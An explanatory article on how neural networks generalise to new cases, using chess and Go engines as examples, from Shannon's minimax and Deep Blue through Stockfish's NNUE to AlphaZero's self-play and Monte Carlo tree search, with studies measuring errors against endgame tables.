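# How deep learning systems generalise from past data to new situations

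## What generalising means, and why board games are used to study it

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs by training a neural network, which is a large adjustable function, on examples. Programmers choose the form of the function and supply the examples, and a training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Generalisation is the trained network's ability to give good answers on cases that were not in its training data. Nearly every use of deep learning depends on this ability, because the photograph, sentence or board position that a user supplies is rarely identical to one from training. Researchers only partly understand why networks generalise as well as they do, and where they fail to. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from programs that play chess and Go.

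Chess games often repeat popular openings, but after perhaps fifteen or twenty moves the players have usually reached a position that no one has played before. A chess program has no record of that position to consult. Its training has produced a set of fixed numbers, the network's parameters, which were shaped by earlier examples. The network takes the position in numerical form and combines it with the parameters through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a judgement about the position. Past games can help with the new position only through the parameters.

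### Training and testing

For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, estimate the chance of winning for every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples, each made up of a position, a move and a percentage. They then trained networks with up to 270 million parameters on these examples.

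At the start the parameters are random and so are the answers. The training program feeds in a batch of examples (4,096 at a time in this case) and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones. Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 bins and had the network give each bin a probability. In its simplest form, the loss for one example is then the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct bin: about 0.7 if the network put half its probability there, and about 4.6 if it put one per cent there. Calculus gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss. The program changes all of them slightly in that direction:

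new θ = old θ − η × (∂L/∂θ)

Here θ is a parameter, L is the loss and η is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent. Ruoss and colleagues used a refined version of it and took 10 million steps, enough to go through the dataset between two and three times.

The formula refers only to the training examples, and a network with enough parameters could in principle lower its loss on them by storing them one by one. Researchers therefore hold some cases back for testing. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives 90 per cent for training and 10 per cent for testing as a typical split. If the network does about as well on the test cases as on the training cases, it has generalised to them. If it does much worse, it has overfitted, meaning it has fitted accidental details of the training examples along with whatever they have in common. When Ruoss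 and colleagues trained on only 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, but the problem went away at 100,000 games. Their test games came from a different month than the training games, although some of the test positions, mostly from openings, also occur in the training data.

### Two kinds of new case

A middlegame from next month's Lichess games is new, but it requires little generalisation because the same sort of people played it, from the same starting position, with the usual pieces. Such a case is called in-distribution, meaning that it is of the same kind as the training data.

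Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) built a harder kind of test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Each side starts a chess game with one queen and two bishops on squares of opposite colours, and a bishop never changes the colour it stands on. White can therefore have three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour, only after a pawn has reached the far end of the board and turned into a new piece. Mészáros and colleagues removed all such boards from the training data, where they had made up 0.43 per cent of positions. A board with three white queens is out-of-distribution for a network trained on the remainder because the training data contained no boards of that kind, although every piece on it moves by familiar rules.

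Whether a position is in-distribution depends on its relation to the training data much more than on its difficulty. A puzzle that defeats most grandmasters can be in-distribution, while an easily won position with three queens is out-of-distribution if the training data had none like it. The answer also depends on what counts as a "kind" of position, so a claim that a network generalises is hard to interpret without knowing which cases the researchers left out of training.

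### Inside the network

A network computes its answer in stages called layers. In the basic design, each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them using the parameters as weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. After training, the parameters stay the same for every position, while the activations change from one position to the next.

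Many recent chess networks are transformers, the design that also underlies language models. A transformer works on a list of items called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a chess network in which each of the 64 squares is a token. The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, and has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer network of this type, which encodes each square as twelve numbers, one for each kind of piece on each side. The number for the piece on the square is 1 and the others are 0. If the square is empty, all twelve are 0. The Leela network expands its description of each square to 768 numbers, which each layer revises.

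Part of this revision happens square by square. The other part, attention, moves information between squares. The network computes a score for every pair of squares from their current activations. It turns each square's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the square receives a mixture of information from all the squares in those proportions. In an example from Monroe and colleagues, a white rook is on c1 and a black knight on c5 is pinned, meaning that it cannot move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. One component of the score favours important pieces, and another favours squares that a rook could reach from c1. Together, they give the knight's square a high weight, so information about the knight flows to the rook's square. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different parameters.

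Leela's earlier networks had no such direct route. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that they updated their description of each square step by step, using information from its immediate neighbours, and had trouble with ideas involving distant squares. The newer design also helps researchers because each activation belongs to a particular square. They can read information from that square with a probe, or replace its activations and see how the network's answer changes.

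After the last layer, the network produces two outputs, the policy and the value. The policy gives every legal move a probability. To compute it, the network scores each pair of starting and destination squares in a 64-by-64 table, with extra computation for pawn promotions. It then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores to probabilities. The value estimates the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss from the position. The network follows exactly the same steps for a position from the training data and for one that nobody has ever played.

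### Three accounts of what the network does

Jenner and colleagues begin by asking whether networks learn algorithms such as look-ahead or are better described as collections of simple heuristics or memorised data. A network would probably handle new positions differently in each case.

Start with memory. A network might match the new position to similar ones from training and blend their answers. Some simpler learning methods, kernel machines among them, openly work like this. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) sets out how such a method compares a new input x with all the training examples and uses the similarities to weight their known answers, y₁ to yₙ:

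f(x) = w₁(x)·y₁ + w₂(x)·y₂ + … + wₙ(x)·yₙ

According to *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), any network trained by gradient descent is approximately equivalent to a machine of this sort. This result alone doesn't show that a network relies on narrow resemblance to its training examples, because the measure of similarity comes from the training run itself. Roughly, two positions count as similar if the same small changes to the parameters would have shifted both answers. That could happen because their pieces stand on the same squares, because both contain a pinned knight, or because both call for the same calculation. The memory account makes a distinct prediction only if similarity is defined narrowly, for example as a shared arrangement of pieces. In that case, accuracy should fall as positions move away from the training examples, and mistakes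 should often be moves that would have been right in a nearby training position.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained image classifiers on random labels, so the networks could only memorise which label went with each image. Networks that started from different random parameters learned the same labels, but their predictions on new images differed more than those of networks trained on meaningful labels. So if two separately trained chess networks choose the same good moves in positions that neither has seen, memorisation alone is a poor explanation. Their agreement does not show what they have in common instead.

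A network might also judge the position using many heuristics, rules of thumb that respond to what is on the board now without working out what follows. Jenner and colleagues mention the knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good moves, and a network could recognise one from the arrangement of the pieces alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found something similar in language models doing arithmetic. Single units inside the models become active when, for instance, one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and an unordered combination of many such units explains most of the models' accuracy. Heuristics carry over to any new position that contains the right features. They should fail when a familiar pattern is present but another detail makes the move bad, such as a bishop on the far side of the board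 that can capture the forking knight.

The remaining possibility is that the network learns a general procedure, a fixed series of steps that works for every case, as column addition does for any two numbers. In chess the obvious candidate is look-ahead, which means representing a move, the reply and the move after that, and using them to choose. A network that does this correctly should have little difficulty with strange positions. It should struggle when the procedure needs too many steps, because a network with 15 layers has only 15 stages of computation. Its activations should also contain traces of the intermediate results, such as future moves.

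Scores on ordinary test games cannot distinguish between these accounts, because each is consistent with good play. The accounts can also be combined, since a single network could recall common openings from memory, judge quiet positions by heuristics and look ahead when pieces are under attack. There are already signs of such mixtures. Monroe and colleagues tested their networks' predictions of human moves on a dataset that omits the first ten moves of every game, because those are easy to memorise. Jenner and colleagues searched for look-ahead in difficult puzzles and do not claim that the network uses it in every position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior (2025)* reports that preferences acquired in training can override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network can contain a procedure that does not determine its move.

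### What games offer, and what they leave out

To test predictions like these, researchers need new cases with known answers, and board games provide them. A short program can list the legal moves in any position, so an illegal answer is easy to catch. Judging whether a legal move is good takes more work. For most chess positions, researchers rely on a strong engine, which gives excellent but inexact estimates. For endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, programmers have computed tables of exact answers by working backwards from checkmate. Researchers can also create new cases by adding a queen or moving one pawn, then work out the right answer again.

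Chess is also too large to store. Lichess' *Op1*, an account of the newest endgame tables, puts the number of legal positions with exactly seven pieces at about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ and with eight at about 3.8 × 10¹⁶. A full set of eight-piece tables is not in prospect. Lichess' current partial set takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions. For the whole game, Tromp reached the estimate in the title of *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* by sampling two million positions at random and determining whether legal moves could lead to each one. The roughly 530 million positions in the data of Ruoss and colleagues are about one in 10³⁶ of that total. This fraction exaggerates how new an ordinary game is, because most legal positions are too bizarre to occur between sensible players. Even so, no network could play many whole games from stored positions alone.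 Go is far larger, with around 10¹⁷⁰ positions in Plaat's table of games.

Games also have a scale of playing strength. The Elo system turns results into ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 0.76 per game on average, and one rated 400 points above should score 0.92. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. For an established adult player below 2400 the multiplier is usually 20, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a loss. Monroe and colleagues give a human range of roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.

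Only differences between ratings within the same pool of players are meaningful. Mészáros and colleagues, for example, ran a tournament between their network and five weakened versions of Stockfish in which the ratings average zero by design. A rating of 0 therefore marks an average entrant in that tournament and cannot be compared with a FIDE or Lichess rating.

Chess and Go allow this precision, but they are closed worlds. Both players see the whole position, the rules do not change during play, and nothing off the board affects the result. Plaat notes that poker, where players hide their cards, is closer to some common real-world decisions. A doctor or an investor usually has to act on partial information, and may not learn for years whether the decision was right. Jenner and colleagues also caution that chess could reward look-ahead to an unusual degree. Finding look-ahead in a chess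 network therefore shows that training can produce it, but not how often training does so elsewhere.

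## How programs with hand-written rules and tree search choose a move

For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote heuristics and look-ahead into their engines by hand. An evaluation function scores each position based on its present features. A tree search plays out possible moves and applies the evaluation function to the positions it reaches. The source code shows which part does what, so these engines are useful to compare trained networks against.

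*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains that a program could, in principle, play perfectly by following every sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes around 10¹²⁰ sequences from the starting position. At a million sequences a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. A practical program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate which side is better.

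### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the four resulting positions in pawns, with higher numbers better for White. The scores are 3 and 5 after A, and 2 and 9 after B.

The program works backwards from these scores. After A, Black's best reply leaves White with 3, so A is worth 3. After B, Black's best reply leaves White with 2, so B is worth 2. White then takes the larger number:

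max( min(3, 5), min(2, 9) ) = max(3, 2) = 3

The program plays A. The 9 is the highest score in the tree, but White would get it only if Black made a mistake. This procedure is called minimax. At any depth, it takes the maximum score where White is to move and the minimum where Black is. Deep searches require a lot of computation, because with w moves in every position, a search d moves deep has to score wᵈ final positions. For 30 moves per position and a depth of six, that is 729 million.

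Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer with less work. After examining A, the program records that White can be sure of at least 3. It then examines the first reply to B and finds the 2. Black can now hold White to at most 2 after B, whatever the other reply is worth, so B cannot be better than A. The program moves on without examining the 9. The name comes from the two bounds that the program keeps. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, and beta is the score Black is already sure of holding White to.

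The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program had come to the 9 before the 2, it would have had to examine both. If it had started with B, it would have had to examine all four positions. In the best case, according to Plaat, the number of final positions falls to

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 3, the number examined above. For the six-move chess tree it gives about 54,000 instead of 729 million. In the same time, a program can search about twice as deep.

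Engines therefore try to examine the best moves first. They search one move deep, then two, then three, and start each round with the moves that scored best in the previous one. Many also try captures early. Plaat reports that in strong programs, the first move examined is the best one in more than 90 per cent of positions.

### Scoring a position

The classical evaluation function is a weighted sum. Programmers choose the features, count them for each side and multiply each difference by a weight. Shannon's example, leaving out a very large term for the king that represents checkmate, was:

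f = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) − 0.5(W − W′) + 0.1(M − M′)

Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W counts three kinds of weak pawn, which Shannon listed separately, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves. Letters with a dash are the same quantities for Black.

Shannon also listed an exposed king as a weakness but gave it no weight. Suppose a programmer subtracts half a pawn for each pawn missing from in front of the king. An invented middlegame position, with equally many weak pawns on both sides, might then score as follows:

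| Feature | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rooks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Bishops and knights | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pawns | 6 | 5 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Pawns missing in front of the king | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Legal moves | 31 | 37 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | | −0.6 |

White is a pawn ahead, but the function scores the position in Black's favour. If the weight for missing pawns were −0.2 instead of −0.5, the total would be zero. The rules of chess don't determine which weight is right. Shannon called the weights for weak pawns and mobility a rough estimate, and described such principles as "generalizations from empirical evidence" that probably always have exceptions.

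Programmers can also have a computer adjust the weights until the scores fit a large collection of grandmaster positions. Plaat notes that the resulting weights often differ considerably from hand-tuned ones, and that many programmers have then moved them back towards more intuitive values.

A weighted sum is reliable only in quiet positions. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, counting the pieces puts White a queen ahead. Engines therefore use quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until no such exchange is in progress.

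### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran this design on special hardware. The team's slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chess chips. Every chip contained a move generator, an evaluation function and the control for an alpha-beta search. The whole machine examined 200 million positions a second on average. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, gives 2 to 2.5 million a second for a single chip, so 480 chips could in theory have reached about a billion. Alpha-beta is hard to divide among many processors because the result from one branch determines how much of the next one needs searching.

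In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) estimated that Kasparov examined two positions a second. To compete while examining 100 million times fewer positions than the computer, he must have been far better at judging them or at choosing which ones to examine.

The Deep Blue team treated speed as secondary, although the machine was famous for it. According to their slides, they aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books and to add terms for every known weakness of computer play. They also left a way to connect extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. They did not use it in the 1997 match, but Hsu reports that they changed the weights of positional features between games. People made these changes after studying the engine's play, and the engine itself learned nothing from one game to the next.

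### Stockfish and its neural network

Stockfish, an open-source engine developed by volunteers, also began with a hand-written evaluation. In June 2020 its developers introduced an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, using an idea from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The first full release with the network, Stockfish 12, came out on 2 September 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. In testing, this version reportedly won ten times as many game pairs as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

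The network has to be fast because the search calls it millions of times a second. Its input is a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, that records which pieces stand on which squares. Most moves change only a few entries, so the engine keeps the first layer's sums from the previous position, subtracts the weights for entries that have become zero and adds those for entries that are no longer zero. It computes only the much smaller later layers from scratch. Because those layers are nonlinear, a piece's value can depend on where the other pieces stand. A weighted sum captures such a combination only if a programmer has added it as a feature.

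*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares old and new versions of Stockfish on positions from a match that Stockfish 8 lost to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught engine. In one position, Stockfish 11, the last version without a neural network, rated Black only about a quarter of a pawn worse, while Stockfish 12 rated Black's position as seriously bad. A few positions from one match are not enough to measure the improvement, but they give an idea of what the old evaluation missed.

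The Stockfish team removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in version 16.1, in 2024, leaving a learned network to evaluate positions. The current version, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. According to its release notes, it gains up to 44 Elo over version 18, and its developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela Chess Zero network. People still choose the network's inputs, such as the new version's features for pairs of pawns, and write the tree search, including its rules about which moves to examine more deeply.

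The Stockfish team reports that version 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. That is only about two and a half times Deep Blue's average, and Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers, so most of its advantage must come from better evaluation and a more selective search. In early 2026 it won its 19th Top Chess Engine Championship title, beating an engine called Reckless by 59 to 41 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela, which uses Monte Carlo tree search and a larger network, has beaten Stockfish in some major competitions with the network design of Monroe and colleagues.

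### What carries over to a new position

A hand-written engine has no training data, but it still has to generalise. Its move generator and minimax procedure apply to every legal position, so they handle a board with three white queens like any other. The evaluation function also returns a score for any position, but the score is less reliable where the features matter differently than they did in the games its programmers knew.

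*Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that Gardner's minichess, which is played on a 5-by-5 board, is a draw with best play. For this work, the researchers adapted a version of Stockfish that still used a hand-written evaluation, mainly by restricting moves to part of the board and changing the rows on which pawns promote. The engine could then play legally and search as before, but its evaluation reached +6 in some completely equal positions. Its weights had come from experience of ordinary chess. In minichess, pawns are soon exchanged or blocked, and extra material can be worth much less.

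Search can make up for some bad scores. If a position looks good but loses a queen three moves later, a deep enough search finds the loss whatever the weights are. But minimax can also make errors worse, because the maximum of many inexact scores tends to be too high. Plaat reports that this seldom makes deeper searches give worse results in practice. The more persistent failures occur when the search stops too early or the score stays wrong however far the search goes.

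### The horizon effect

Suppose an engine playing White searches six moves ahead. Its bishop is trapped, and Black can capture it on the sixth move. White can offer a pawn with a threat that forces Black to take it. Every other move scores −3 because the search sees the bishop captured. The pawn offer adds two moves, which delays the bishop's capture until the eighth move, beyond the end of the search, so it scores only −1. The engine gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice and gives up another. It ends up losing the bishop and two pawns instead of the bishop alone.

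This is the horizon effect. UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999) illustrate it with a trapped bishop of this kind and give three remedies. Programmers can add a feature for trapped bishops, make the whole search deeper, or have the engine search further in the lines where it gives pawns away. According to the notes, the last is the most effective general solution. Many engines look one move further after a check or a capture, although this can make the tree too large in positions with many captures.

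Searching deeper does not entirely solve the problem. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes a position in which White has a forced checkmate but Black can delay it with a long series of pointless moves. Most chess engines struggle with this position. A tree search has to work through the delaying moves, while a human can consider them all together and see that they make no difference.

### Fortresses

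In a fortress, the side with less material holds a draw because the opponent has no way to break in. A weighted sum scores the position as a large advantage for the opponent because of the extra pieces. Searching further doesn't correct the score, because the opponent still has those pieces at the end of every line. The search can recognise the draw only when it reaches a repeated position or a point where each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the 50-move limit usually lies far beyond the search.

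In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) used this lack of progress as a partly automatic test for fortresses. In a winning position, the stronger side should be able to show progress as the engine searches deeper. If it cannot, the position may be a fortress. The method works with any standard engine, but Guid and Bratko left open whether it would be practical to build the test into one.

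*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress against Stockfish from a lost position. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still gave a score of +7. Its score stayed above +3, roughly a 99 per cent chance of winning, for more than 100 moves, and the game ended in a draw. Stockfish was already using NNUE by then, but its small learned evaluation and enormous search had not identified the draw. A network with 243 million parameters, without any search, gave a 76 per cent probability of a draw and put 93 per cent of its policy on the only move that held the position. Monroe and Chalmers had trained this network and chose the game to illustrate its strengths, so the game is weak evidence of how often Stockfish misjudges fortresses.

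## How a learned network and tree search work together

Stockfish combines a small, fast network with a very large search. DeepMind's AlphaZero, and engines modelled on it such as Leela, combine a much larger network with a far smaller search. In these engines, the network's policy output determines which moves the search examines first, and its value output estimates how good the resulting positions are. AlphaZero used the search to produce its own training data, so it needed no human games.

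### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Alpha-beta search had never worked well in Go, where a typical position has about 250 legal moves and is hard to score by simple counting. According to Plaat, the first big advance came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search. Programs using this method judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games, called rollouts, from it to the end and averaging the results. They spent most of their time on moves that had done well so far. This approach brought them to a strong amateur level.

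AlphaGo added neural networks to tree search. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move in 57 per cent of test positions. They made a copy of this network stronger by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They then trained a value network to predict the winner of games that the stronger copy played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

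The value network at first memorised its training data. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same winner, so the network could recognise the game and reproduce the result. The team then generated 30 million new positions by self-play, each from a different game. After training on these, the network did almost as well on the test positions, with an error of 0.234, as on the training positions, with an error of 0.226.

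*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, rollouts or hand-designed input features. A single network produced both policy and value. Starting from random parameters, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it after less than 24 hours of training.

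AlphaGo Zero still relied on some facts about Go that don't hold for chess. A Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, so the team got eight training examples from each one. Every game also ended in a win or a loss. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and games can be drawn. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), removed both assumptions and used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. Its developers still supplied the rules of each game, an input laid out like the board, and a measure of how many legal moves a position usually has.

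The final version of this work is *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. In Go, AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero, despite no longer using the board's symmetries. In chess, it played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, winning 155 games, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Stockfish's evaluation was still hand-written at the time.

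### How the search chooses what to examine

AlphaZero's search starts from the current position and builds a tree one position at a time. For every move in the tree, the program stores its policy probability P, the number of times the search has visited it, and Q, the average value of the positions reached through it. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At each step down the tree, the program follows the move with the highest score:

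score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the search explores, and the total covers all moves from the same position. The first part of the score favours moves that have turned out well, and the second part is a bonus for moves with a high policy probability and few visits.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 12 visits so far, all to two of the twelve legal moves:

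| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 10 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Each of the other ten | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.16 |

For A, the calculation is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.6 × √12 / 11 = 0.38. For B, it is 0.30 + 1.5 × 0.1 × √12 / 3 = 0.47. The program explores B next, although the policy gave A six times B's probability.

The program continues down the tree from B until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, giving a value and a probability for each legal move. The program then adds the position to the tree and updates the visit counts and averages of all the moves that led to it, which completes one simulation. If the new value is −0.15, B's average drops from 0.30 to 0.15 and its score drops to 0.29. A's score rises slightly to 0.40, so the next simulation goes back to A. After the last simulation, the program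 plays the move with the most visits.

This selectivity can delay the discovery of a good move. Suppose the policy gives a winning move a probability of only 0.001, and another move keeps an average value of 0.10. The winning move's score before its first visit is 0.0015 × √(total visits), which does not exceed 0.10 until the search has made more than 4,400 visits. An alpha-beta search would have examined the move much earlier unless its own rules had discarded it. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) tested both types of engine on Plaskett's Puzzle, a famous composed ending, in *Chess AI*. They found that Stockfish did better than Leela, but one puzzle is little evidence of how often this happens.

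### Averages instead of minimax

AlphaZero averages the scores in a branch instead of using minimax. In the earlier minimax example, Black's replies led to scores of 3 and 5 after move A, and 2 and 9 after move B. A was the right choice. If each reply received equal visits, the averages would be 4 and 5.5, which would wrongly favour B. But the search also applies its selection formula on Black's turns, with the values reversed, so most visits go to Black's better reply. If that reply receives 95 per cent of them, the averages are 3.1 for A and 2.35 for B, which correctly favours A.

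Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because a network can badly misjudge individual positions. Minimax can carry the largest of these errors up to the current position, whereas an average over many positions tends to cancel them. This works only if some errors are too high and others too low. If the network overrates every position of a certain type, the average will be too high.

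### The self-play loop

To train AlphaZero, DeepMind had it play both sides of each game, with an 800-simulation search for every move. For each position, the program saved how the search had divided its visits among the possible moves and, once the game was over, the result. DeepMind then trained the network's policy output to match the visit shares and its value output to predict the result.

Suppose the search visits three moves 560, 160 and 80 times. The policy target, π, is then 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Before the search, the network had given these moves probabilities p of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and had estimated the value v at 0.2. The player to move goes on to win, so the result z is 1. The loss is:

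loss = (z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + π₃ log p₃) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and it shrinks as the value estimate gets closer to the result. The second is 1.14, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the policy matched the visit shares exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by a small constant k, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages overfitting by keeping the parameters small. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, and the program uses the updated network in later games.

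The loop improves the network because the search usually finds better moves than the policy alone. Training shifts the policy towards the search's choices, so the next search starts from better candidate moves. The network also learns to produce some answers immediately that previously required hundreds of evaluations. Because the network uses the same parameters for every position, training on the result of one search can also change its output for positions that no search has examined.

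The value target is less reliable for any single position, because a player can lose from a good position by making a mistake later. These errors tend to average out over many games, and DeepMind's chess run produced 44 million games in about nine hours.

A self-taught engine could miss good moves indefinitely if its policy never suggested them. AlphaGo Zero's designers therefore mixed random noise into the policy at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves, they also had the program choose moves in proportion to how often the search had visited them, which gave it more varied positions to learn from. Even so, Silver and colleagues were surprised by how late it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

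### What comes from past games and what is new

In a new position, past games affect the engine's choice only through the policy and the value. The program calculates the visit counts and averages from scratch for that position.

The search still depends heavily on the network, which provides nearly every evaluation in the tree. The search can correct a bad first judgement when it reaches later positions that the network judges more accurately, or when it reaches the end of the game, where the rules give the exact result. These exact results and the rules for which positions can follow from each move are the only parts of the calculation that do not depend on training.

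AlphaGo's search worked better with a policy trained only on human moves than with a copy that had been improved through self-play, even though the self-play copy won more than 80 per cent of the games between them when both played without search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other copy to pick a single best one.

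### Sixty thousand positions against sixty million

AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many chess positions per second as Stockfish. DeepMind (2018) reports about 60,000 for AlphaZero and roughly 60 million for Stockfish, while the 2017 preprint gives 80,000 and 70 million.

AlphaZero searched about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but it did not necessarily calculate less overall, because each network evaluation takes far more arithmetic than a hand-written one. In AlphaGo, the full policy network needed 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the 2 microseconds needed by the simple weighted-sum policy in its rollouts. If AlphaZero's evaluation took a thousand times as much arithmetic as Stockfish's, the two engines would do the same amount of arithmetic per second, and if it took ten thousand times as much, AlphaZero would do ten times as much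 as Stockfish.

Both engines ran on 44 processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which Stockfish could not have used. Before the match, AlphaZero's self-play had run on 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours. The four TPUs it used in the match would have needed about 15 months to do the same work.

AlphaZero beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time but, according to chess24, lost with a thirtieth. The network was the same in both cases, so the search must have contributed a good deal to AlphaZero's strength.

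The match does not show that Monte Carlo tree search is better than alpha-beta, because the two engines also evaluated positions very differently. RamaChess' *Stockfish 18 vs Leela*, an unsigned online archive, lists 968 more recent games in which both engines used networks. Stockfish won 262, lost 100 and drew 606.

### Leela against perfect endgame play

Matches show which engine is stronger, but not how often either one makes a mistake. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) measured Leela's mistakes by comparing its moves with exact endgame tables. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that kept a win but delayed it still counted as correct. The study left out positions where every legal move led to the same result.

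They tested a strong network and a weak one from an early stage of the same training run. Each chose moves first from its policy alone and then with a search of 400 simulations. Across six types of four-piece ending, with 20.6 million positions in total, the results were:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

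Search reduced the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67. Better training therefore also made search more effective. The strong network made fewer mistakes without search than the weak network made with 400 simulations. In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it.

Haque and colleagues sorted queen-against-rook endings by the number of moves to checkmate or, for drawn positions, by how long a losing mistake would take to be punished. Without search, the strong network made more mistakes at lengths that were rare in the table. With search, its remaining mistakes were all in positions where the line was long. This is what one would expect if training covers rare cases poorly and a short search cannot reach distant results. The evidence about training is indirect, though, because the researchers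 counted positions in the table, not in Leela's training games.

Search sometimes made Leela's move worse. In one position, White could win by advancing a pawn to d4 but would only draw by moving the king to b3. The policy slightly favoured the pawn move, with 35.6 per cent against 34.8, but the value wrongly favoured the king move, with 0.15 against 0.11. With up to 1,600 simulations, Leela therefore chose the king move. From 2,700 simulations on, the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and Leela chose the pawn move. In another position, the policy and the early search were both wrong, and Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to find a winning move.

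In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) found that searching 400 positions also greatly reduced Stockfish's mistakes in four-piece endings and narrowed the gap between the two engines. They set both engines to a rating of 2850, so their figures do not describe either at full strength.

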